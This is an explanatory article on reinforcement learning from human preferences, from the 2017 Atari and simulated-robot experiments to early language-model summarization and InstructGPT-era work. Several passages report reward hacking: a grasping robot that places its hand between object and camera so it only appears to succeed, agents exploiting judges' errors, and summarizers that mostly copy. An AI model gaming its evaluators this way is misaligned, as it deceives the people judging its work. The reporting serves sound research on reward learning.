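# Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences: From Atari and Simulated Robots to Language Models

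## What does it mean to learn a behaviour from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a machine-learning system when nobody can write a formula for what the system should do. People look at two examples of its behaviour and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to score any behaviour, and the system then learns by trial and error to score higher. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought it to modern deep learning by training agents to play Atari video games and move simulated robots. People compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and their feedback covered less than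 1% of the agents' interactions with the game or simulator.

Researchers later applied the same method to language models, which are programs that generate text, first for tasks such as summarization and then for chat. This version is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as central to the development of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2022. Comparing the 2017 system with language-model RLHF requires some reinforcement learning vocabulary, which is easiest to learn from a game.

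### The agent and its environment

Suppose a program plays Pong, Atari's version of table tennis, in which a player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. At each time step the program receives the screen and chooses a move, and the game computes the next screen. The program receives a reward of 1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 on every other step. The program is called the agent, and whatever responds to its moves is called the environment.

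The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the starting state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ (explained below) and the transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the probability of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The name refers to the Russian mathematician Markov's assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Treating a single frame of Pong as the state breaks this assumption, because the frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Christiano and colleagues followed the usual practice of stacking four frames, which reveals the motion.

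A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, here a neural network that turns the screen into a probability for each move. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The agent can change the $\pi$ factors by learning. The game determines the $P$ factors, and the agent usually has no formula for them.

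### Return, value and credit

The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Say three steps remain in a rally and the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. At a discount of 0.99, the return is $0 + 0.99 \cdot 0 + 0.99^2 \cdot 1 = 0.9801$. At a discount of 1, the return is 1.

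Discounting keeps the sum finite when play never ends, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones. According to Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent with $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ plans as if it had about $T$ steps left. Christiano and colleagues used 0.99 for Atari, so their agents looked roughly 100 steps ahead, or about seven seconds of play at their frame rate. A discount of 1 is fine when the length of an episode is fixed and known in advance.

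The value function $V(s)$ is the average return the policy gets from state $s$. In Pong it is high when the ball is flying towards a corner that the opponent's paddle cannot reach, even though nobody has scored yet. $Q(s,a)$ is the same average with the first action fixed at $a$, and the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If the policy moves up or down with equal probability, and moving up leads to an average return of 0.8 and moving down to 0.2, the state's value is 0.5. Moving up then has an advantage of 0.3 and moving down has an advantage of −0.3.

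These quantities help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. *pong RL*, a set of worked notes on training a Pong agent, illustrates the problem with a paddle stroke that brings no reward itself but may send the ball past the opponent. Before the point is scored, the agent makes many more moves, most of them irrelevant. A critic, a network that estimates the value function, can help the agent credit the stroke sooner. If the stroke raises the estimated value from 0.4 to 0.9, the agent can immediately credit it with $0 + 0.99 \cdot 0.9 - 0.4 \approx 0.49$.

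### How a policy improves

Policy-gradient methods are the family that Christiano and colleagues used, and the usual choice for language models too. Let the policy play for a while. For each action it took, estimate the advantage. Then adjust the network's weights $\theta$ so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. As a formula, the direction of the adjustment is

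$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In the example above, suppose the policy moves up. One update with a learning rate of 1, applied directly to the scores from which the network computes its two probabilities, raises the probability of moving up from 0.50 to about 0.57. Thousands of such updates produce a policy that can play the game.

The transition dynamics are part of the trajectory's probability, but they do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the formula when we differentiate the logarithm of that probability. The agent can therefore learn Pong without a formula for how the ball bounces, as long as it can play. The dynamics still matter, since they determine which states the agent visits and what the advantages are. The reward needs no formula either. In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only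 the policy's log-probability is differentiated, and the return or advantage is a number that scales the result. That number can come from any source, including a network that has learned from people's choices.

The method's weakness is that it can reinforce only what the policy tries. A new Pong agent moves its paddle more or less at random, and if it never returned a ball, no update could teach it to. Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet known in order to find better ones, but such an action may lose the point.

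### The case with one step

A contextual bandit is a one-step decision problem. The agent sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward, and its action has no effect on the next context. In Murphy's online advertising example in *Reinforcement Learning*, the context is the web page a person is reading, the action is the advertisement to show, and the reward is a click. Pong would become a contextual bandit if the game showed an unrelated screen after every move and rewarded each move immediately.

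Much of the machinery above is then unnecessary. The return is the single reward, the discount factor drops out, and there are no earlier actions to share the credit. The agent still has to explore, because it does not know which advertisement people will click on until it shows a few.

### Why people compare

A programmer can write the reward for Pong in one line, because the game keeps score. Christiano and colleagues give the harder examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that earns a high score but is not what anyone wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases from earlier work, including agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

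People could instead demonstrate the task, and the agent could imitate them or infer a reward from what they did. This fails when people can recognize good behaviour but cannot perform it, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is very unlike a human's. A person could also watch the agent and reward it directly, but deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch it all is impractical. With a reward model, people judge only a small sample of the behaviour and the model scores the rest.

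People are asked to compare two behaviours instead of scoring each one out of ten mainly because comparisons are easier to give. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. They also tested how well each kind of label trains a reward model, using the tasks' true rewards in place of human judgment. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, perhaps because the scale of the rewards varied so widely, but neither kind of label was consistently better on Atari. People can still make mistakes when comparing behaviours, and Kaufmann and colleagues note the worry that an agent may learn to exploit these errors.

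### From a difference of scores to a probability

A reward model must produce numbers, and the data are only choices. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each behaviour a score $R$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

In the 2017 system, the score of a clip is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. When two clips have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

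Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. The reward model assigns a score to each option, the formula converts the scores into a predicted probability for the choice the person made, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If $A$'s score is 2 higher than $B$'s, the loss is about 0.13 when the person picks $A$ and about 2.13 when they pick $B$. In the second case, the update moves the two scores closer together.

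The model's predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. Liu and colleagues note that only reward differences are identifiable from such data, so zero on the learned scale has no meaning of its own. The model also measures strength of preference by how often people agree, so if everyone slightly prefers $A$, the formula treats $A$ as far better. A single scale also cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which people prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$.

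The reward model learns to predict people's choices between behaviours they have seen. Trainers then optimise the policy to score as high as possible under that model, and the policy may end up with behaviour that no person ever judged. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can lead to poor policies even when the reward model seems to fit the comparisons well.

### A language model as a policy

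A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. It is therefore already a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18.

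This policy exists before anyone has compared anything. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, leaves it able to write fluently, whereas an untrained Pong network just twitches the paddle. Reinforcement learning can damage that ability, so trainers want to know how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

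$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when their distributions match. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. It stays finite if the policy stops using one of the reference model's tokens, but becomes infinite if the policy uses a token to which the reference model gives zero probability. Language-model RLHF subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting away from the reference model.

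### Four features of the 2017 system

How much of the 2017 method remains in language-model RLHF depends on four features: many-step control, environment dynamics, exploration, and a reward model that learns during training. Control took many steps because each joystick move or joint torque changed the situations that followed. The dynamics belonged to a game or physics simulator, and the agents could learn their effects only by acting. The agents had to explore because their policies started as randomly initialized networks. The reward model kept learning because the agents kept reaching situations that earlier comparisons did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues fitted it only to comparisons from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

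## How did the 2017 system learn Atari games and robot movements?

The 2017 system trains its policy and its reward model at the same time. Both networks start with no knowledge of the task and never receive the game's score, so people's choices between clips are their only guidance.

### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues divided the work into three processes. In the acting process, the policy plays, the reward model scores each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the predicted reward. The labelling process shows a person pairs of clips from that play. The fitting process trains the reward model on the person's choices so far.

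The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps playing while the person decides. It uses the latest version of the reward model. Each new version changes what the policy learns, which changes the clips the person sees next.

This arrangement is useful because a simulator can run much faster than a person can give feedback. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second, while the person gave about five hours of feedback.

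### Training the policy

Once the reward model gives a reward for every step, the policy is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a critic alongside the policy. Sixteen copies of the game run in parallel, and after every five steps the algorithm estimates the advantages and updates the policy once. For the robots, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities.

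Unusually, the reward changes during training. A move that earned a high predicted reward early on may earn a low one after the next hundred comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because these work well when the reward changes. They kept each algorithm's standard settings except for TRPO's entropy bonus, which encourages exploration. The choice of algorithm turned out not to be essential. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) replaced A2C with a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the highest-valued one, and reported comparable success in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

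To test whether an agent could learn from people, the experiments had to keep it from finding out the goal in some other way. An Atari screen displays the score, so Christiano and colleagues covered it with a black rectangle. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, and they withheld the signals that mark the end of an episode. On the robot tasks, they removed the penalty for large joint torques because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

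### What people saw and judged

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot) and about 1.7 seconds on Atari (25 steps). The two clips in a pair almost never began from the same state. The person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded any pair the person could not compare. Answers took three to five seconds on average.

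Most of the judges were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. Before judging Atari clips, they played the game for five minutes, because a short clip of an unfamiliar game can be hard to interpret. The instructions told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judging only the events they could see and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. For example, a clip of an agent with one life left returning the ball was better than a clip of an agent with three lives left missing it.

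This rule matters because a clip's score is the sum of the rewards inside it. If contractors took earlier good fortune into account, the system would assign reward for it to steps that did not cause it. The reinforcement learning algorithm already traces a good position back to the moves that led there. The instructions also covered clips that began after the agent had died. Contractors were told to treat these as average play, but to mark a clip as bad if it showed the death itself.

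The robot tasks came with more detailed rules. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and use height only to break ties. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, they had to rate staying at a middling distance throughout above being close for half the clip and far away for the rest. Because the contractors were applying a written definition of the goal, the benchmark experiments show how well comparisons can pass such a definition on to an agent, but they are weaker evidence about goals that nobody can put into words.

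### From a choice between clips to a reward for each step

The reward model $\hat r$ takes one step of behaviour and returns one number. On the robot tasks its input is the observation and the action, and on Atari it is the last four frames. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the Bradley–Terry formula with the summed rewards written out is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

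Here $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. The sums have no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that people do not care when in a clip a good event happens.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 for one Atari clip, an average of 0.048 per step, and to 0.2 for the other. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. If the person does prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training pushes the two sums further apart.

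A single comparison doesn't show which of the 25 steps made the clip better. The loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards in each clip, so the update pushes the predicted reward of every step in the winning clip up by the same amount, and that of every step in the losing clip down. The model learns which steps matter by training on many pairs. Frames in which the ball passes the opponent's paddle appear mostly in winning clips, while frames in which the ball drifts across the middle of the screen appear in both winning and losing clips, so the upward and downward pushes on them roughly cancel.

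The plain formula handles mistakes badly. If the sums differ by 10, it gives the lower clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and one slip of the finger produces a loss of 10. People make errors at a fairly steady rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time:

$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.1 \times 0.5.$$

In the example with sums of 1.2 and 0.2, the prediction falls from 0.73 to 0.71. For the slip, the predicted probability cannot fall below 5%, so the loss is about 3 instead of 10. The update from that label also shrinks almost to nothing, so one mistaken answer no longer distorts the model.

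### Fitting a network to a few thousand labels

A few thousand comparisons are very little data for a neural network. On Atari, the reward model trained on about one label for every ten steps of play, or roughly five million over a full run, counting repeats. It used each of the 5,500 distinct labels about 900 times on average, so it could easily have memorized them.

The main protection is an ensemble of three reward models. Each model trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. For each model, Christiano and colleagues held out $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, to check its predictions. They adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on this held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. On Atari they also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network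 during training.

The policy's reward is the average of the three models' predictions. Each model's predictions are rescaled before averaging, because a model with a much wider range of outputs would otherwise dominate the average. The final reward has a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. The scale must be fixed because the policy's training is sensitive to the size of the rewards.

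*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a programmer's account of rebuilding the system, describes training runs that failed for a couple of months because of a fault in the normalization of rewards and pixel data. The reward model's accuracy looked fine the whole time. Accuracy measures only whether the model gives the preferred clip the higher total reward, so it can be high even when the policy receives rewards on a useless scale.

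### Which clips to show, and when

Because the person's time is limited, the system tries to choose the pairs of clips that will improve the reward model most. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs from recent play. Each of the three models predicts the person's choice for every candidate, and the system keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models give the left clip chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.107. If they give 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, it is about 0.002, so the system would favor the first pair. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, because ideally the system would estimate how much each answer would improve the agent.

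Labels come quickly at first and then more slowly. On Atari, people compared 500 pairs from a randomly initialized policy, and the reward model trained on these for 200 passes before the policy began to learn. This reduced the risk that the policy would settle irreversibly into bad habits under an untrained reward model. After $T$ frames the labelling rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6},$$

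so it had halved by 5 million frames and fallen to a tenth by 45 million. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the random policy, and the rate halved after 2 million frames. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new situations carried enough weight once the total had grown large.

The share of behaviour that a person judged was tiny. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most

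$$5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25 = 275{,}000 \text{ steps},$$

which is 0.55% of 50 million. That is about five hours of footage. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. They concluded that using even fewer labels would bring diminishing returns, because the two costs were already similar.

### Results on the robot tasks

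The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: keeping a single or a double pendulum upright, reaching a target with an arm, and moving five bodies called Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant. Each task has a known reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agents trained on human labels and used only to measure their performance. They compared these agents with others trained directly on the true reward, and with others trained on synthetic labels, which a program produced by always preferring the clip with the higher true reward.

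With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, although its progress was less stable. At three to five seconds per answer, giving 700 labels takes between 35 minutes and an hour. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This is surprising because the labels contain no information beyond that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is better shaped, meaning that it gives credit earlier. A movement that usually precedes a high reward tends to appear in preferred clips, so the reward model scores it highly, and the policy has an easier signal to follow. They add that the difference may come from the scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus.

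Human judgment helped in a similar way on Ant, a four-legged robot. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels worked significantly better than the synthetic ones. The true reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

The human results come from a single run per task, while the other curves average five runs. One of the authors gave the feedback for Reacher and Cheetah. Reinforcement learning results vary considerably between runs. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes settings that had worked on a simple task but succeeded in only one of three repeats. Small differences between the human and synthetic curves therefore mean little, though the method's success across all eight tasks is harder to attribute to luck.

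### Results on Atari

The seven games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Human judges gave 5,500 labels per game. Christiano and colleagues list the synthetic label counts as 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robots. This is probably a copying error, because the same passage reports results with 3,300 synthetic labels and the later Atari experiments use 5,500.

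On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough for the agents to match or come close to the results of training on the true score. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic labels eventually performed near that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached it but still improved substantially. They often passed the first level of Space Invaders, and they scored 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

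On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels performed about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons: people make mistakes, different contractors judge differently, and contractors work at uneven rates, so the labels bunch up in narrow stretches of the agent's learning. Enduro was an exception. There, training on human labels beat A2C trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

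Qbert was the clear failure. With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level of the game, in which the player hops around a pyramid of tiles to change their colour. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be confusing. Ibarz and colleagues, who used the same kind of labels, later found that over 25 steps the reward model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while the model trained on synthetic labels picked them up. Over 1,000 steps, both models tracked the true score well. Ibarz and colleagues' agents also learned from human demonstrations, so their results do not show that better clips alone would have been enough for the 2017 agent to succeed.

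Human judges can also make results worse by trying to help. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels did clearly worse than synthetic ones on Breakout and Pong, and traced this to judges who tried to shape the reward but produced one that did not match the score. Similar shaping helped on the Ant task, so human shaping is not reliably better or worse than synthetic labels based on the score.

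A public reimplementation from outside the original team, *learning from human preferences*, repeated at least part of the work. It trained one agent to play Pong from synthetic labels and another to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human labels.

### Behaviours with no score

Benchmarks with a known reward are useful for measuring the method, but it is meant for tasks without one. Christiano and colleagues tested it on three such tasks, giving the feedback themselves. The simulated robot Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The Cheetah robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars, which the game's score does not reward. This took about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, although changes in the background confused the agent.

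OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, adds that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips total 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of that experience. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on the robot's height, joint movements and backward drift, and it produced a less elegant backflip. Since no true reward exists to check against, the evidence is a set of videos and the researchers' own opinion of them.

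The post also describes a failure that more labels would not necessarily fix. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The judges could not tell the difference in a flat image. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

### Which parts of the design mattered?

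Christiano and colleagues tested the design with ablations, removing one component at a time. They used synthetic labels, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game, and averaged results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. The most informative tests were those that collected all the labels at the start of training and those that changed how clips were chosen, how long they were or what type of label was used.

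Choosing clips by disagreement had no clear advantage over choosing them at random. In one test, the system did better on some tasks with random pairs than with pairs the ensemble chose. Ibarz and colleagues also found no improvement over random selection and dropped the ensemble method, which slowed down updates to their reward model. Disagreement may not have helped because the models disagree most about strange or ambiguous clips, which are not necessarily the ones that matter for good play.

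The test with a single reward model is harder to interpret because it changed two things at once. Disagreement can't be measured without an ensemble, so this version also had to choose its clips at random. Comparing it with the random-selection runs, which kept the ensemble, would give a fair estimate of what averaging three models contributes. Christiano and colleagues plot both sets of curves but draw no separate conclusion about the single model.

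When Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames on the robot tasks, they found that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to answer. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so cutting a clip below one or two seconds saved hardly any effort. With longer clips, answering time grew in proportion to length. They aimed for the shortest clip in this range.

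Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model trained to predict each clip's true total reward against one trained on comparisons between clips. Comparisons clearly worked better only on the robot tasks. A few very large rewards can dominate training on total rewards. On Atari, the researchers had clipped the rewards so that in effect only their sign counted, which removed this problem.

Tests with synthetic labels cannot show whether people find comparisons easier than scores, or longer clips easier to follow, because a program never misreads a clip or grows tired. The evidence for those claims comes from the researchers' experience with human judges. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared the usual kind of synthetic label with labels from a crowd of people on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. The synthetic labels were a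 good substitute for human ones only under some circumstances. Policies could perform similarly even when the two sets of labels often disagreed.

### Earlier work on learning from preferences

Researchers had trained agents from preferences for several years before 2017. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) divides this work into methods that learn a policy directly, a model of the preferences, or a reward function. Christiano and colleagues learned a reward function, and followed Akrour and colleagues' work from 2012 and 2014 most closely. That work dealt with small problems, such as control tasks with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. The 2017 tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom or raw pixels as input, which called for neural networks and far more data. Akrour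 and colleagues had also asked people to compare whole trajectories. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. In another approach, TAMER, a person rates the agent's actions as it performs them, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Like the 2017 system, TAMER learns a model of human feedback, but researchers had applied it to much simpler settings, where an agent can learn a good policy relatively quickly.

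## How was the method carried over to summarization and chat?

Researchers at OpenAI applied the 2017 method to language models in three papers, all co-authored by Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked only on summaries and put much more effort into the human labels. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to almost any written instruction and produced InstructGPT.

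As in the 2017 system, all three papers used human comparisons, a reward model fitted to them and a policy-gradient algorithm. But their policies started as models that could already write, so the papers added a second term to the objective to protect that ability.

### The shared objective

The policy is trained to maximize the average value of

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

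Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the policy's response and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that response. $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\rho(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities of the response under the policy and the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The logarithm is positive when training has made a response more likely. Its average over the policy's responses is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so this term is called the KL penalty. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats.

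Stiennon and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer with the penalty coefficient $\beta$ set to 0.05, and the policy ended up 14 nats from its reference model. A typical summary from the policy was then about $e^{14}$, or 1.2 million, times as probable as under the reference model. Over 40 tokens, that amounts to a factor of about 1.4 per token. The penalty was $0.05 \times 14 = 0.7$, so the change was worthwhile only if it raised the reward model's score by more than 0.7. At that lead, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring response 67% of the time.

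Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues and gave several reasons for using it. It serves the same purpose as the entropy bonus in the 2017 system, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the story tasks it was also part of the goal, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

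A programming error showed what the reward and the penalty each do. It flipped the sign of both. Flipping only the reward would probably have produced gibberish, but with the penalty flipped too, the policy wrote fluent text that was as bad as possible by the labellers' standards. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

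### One score for a whole response

The 2017 reward model scored each step and added up the scores in a clip. The language reward model reads the prompt and the complete response and returns a single number. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four responses to the same prompt and asked for the best one. If $b$ is the chosen response, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

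With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. With four, a response that scores 1 has a predicted 48% chance of being chosen over three that score 0. Showing four options makes good use of labellers' time, since they have to read the prompt anyway.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to comparing pairs of outputs, and so to the Bradley–Terry loss. Ouyang and colleagues used the same loss but asked people to rank four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs and so in several separate updates. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved the problem.

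Two responses to the same prompt start from the same point, so labellers no longer need the 2017 rule about ignoring earlier good luck. If the reward model added 5 points to every response to a question about cooking, comparisons would not reveal it, because both responses in a pair would get the same 5 points. In a game, a similar bonus for certain screens would lead the agent to seek them out. A language policy cannot choose its prompts, so the cooking bonus would not change which response is best.

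The zero point of the reward scores is arbitrary, so each team had to choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses their labellers had written.

The three papers drop several parts of the 2017 reward model. Their losses make no allowance for random answers, and each policy trains against one reward model instead of an ensemble. Ziegler and colleagues mention choosing the most informative comparisons only as a possible extension. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a number, so it doesn't have to learn language from the labels. It trains for a single pass over the labels, whereas the Atari reward model reused each label many times.

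Ziegler and colleagues also tried to use one network as both the policy and the reward model. They could not get it to work because the policy trained on two million responses, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels.

### Continuing a story

For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues took a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights) and trained it further on a collection of books. The policy then received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote the next 24. Labellers picked the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other.

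The policy trained for two million episodes, each consisting of one excerpt and one continuation. The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, as does TRPO, the algorithm used for the 2017 robots. They adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target of 10 nats for the positive style and 6 for the descriptive one, because runs with the same fixed $\beta$ had sometimes ended up at very different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare.

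Five thousand comparisons were enough to tune a model whose continuations labellers preferred over those of the untuned model 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Quadrupling the labels to 20,000 made almost no difference, and neither did collecting labels while the policy trained. Each comparison covered four continuations, so the 5,000 comparisons covered 20,000 continuations, or 1% of the two million that the reward model scored, about as small a share as in 2017.

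The researchers also repeated the 2017 test with synthetic labels, using as the true reward a classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews to recognize positive text. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 synthetic labels worked nearly as well as training on the classifier directly. Labellers preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to one trained on the classifier in 77% of contexts, because the classifier, which had learned from product reviews, did not capture what people considered a happy story.

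### Summarizers that copied

Summarization was harder. Ziegler and colleagues used two datasets: news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a set of Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. The policy read up to 500 tokens and wrote up to 75. It started from GPT-2 with no training on human summaries. The main runs used 60,000 labels, which the researchers kept collecting as the policy changed.

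Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to those of untuned GPT-2 on 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles, and to human-written summaries on 96% and 84%. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A baseline that repeated the source's first three sentences beat the trained model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

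The policy was at least selective about what it copied. About 28% of its Reddit summaries began with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". This does not prove that the reward model had learned to reward relevance, since untuned GPT-2 also skipped greetings.

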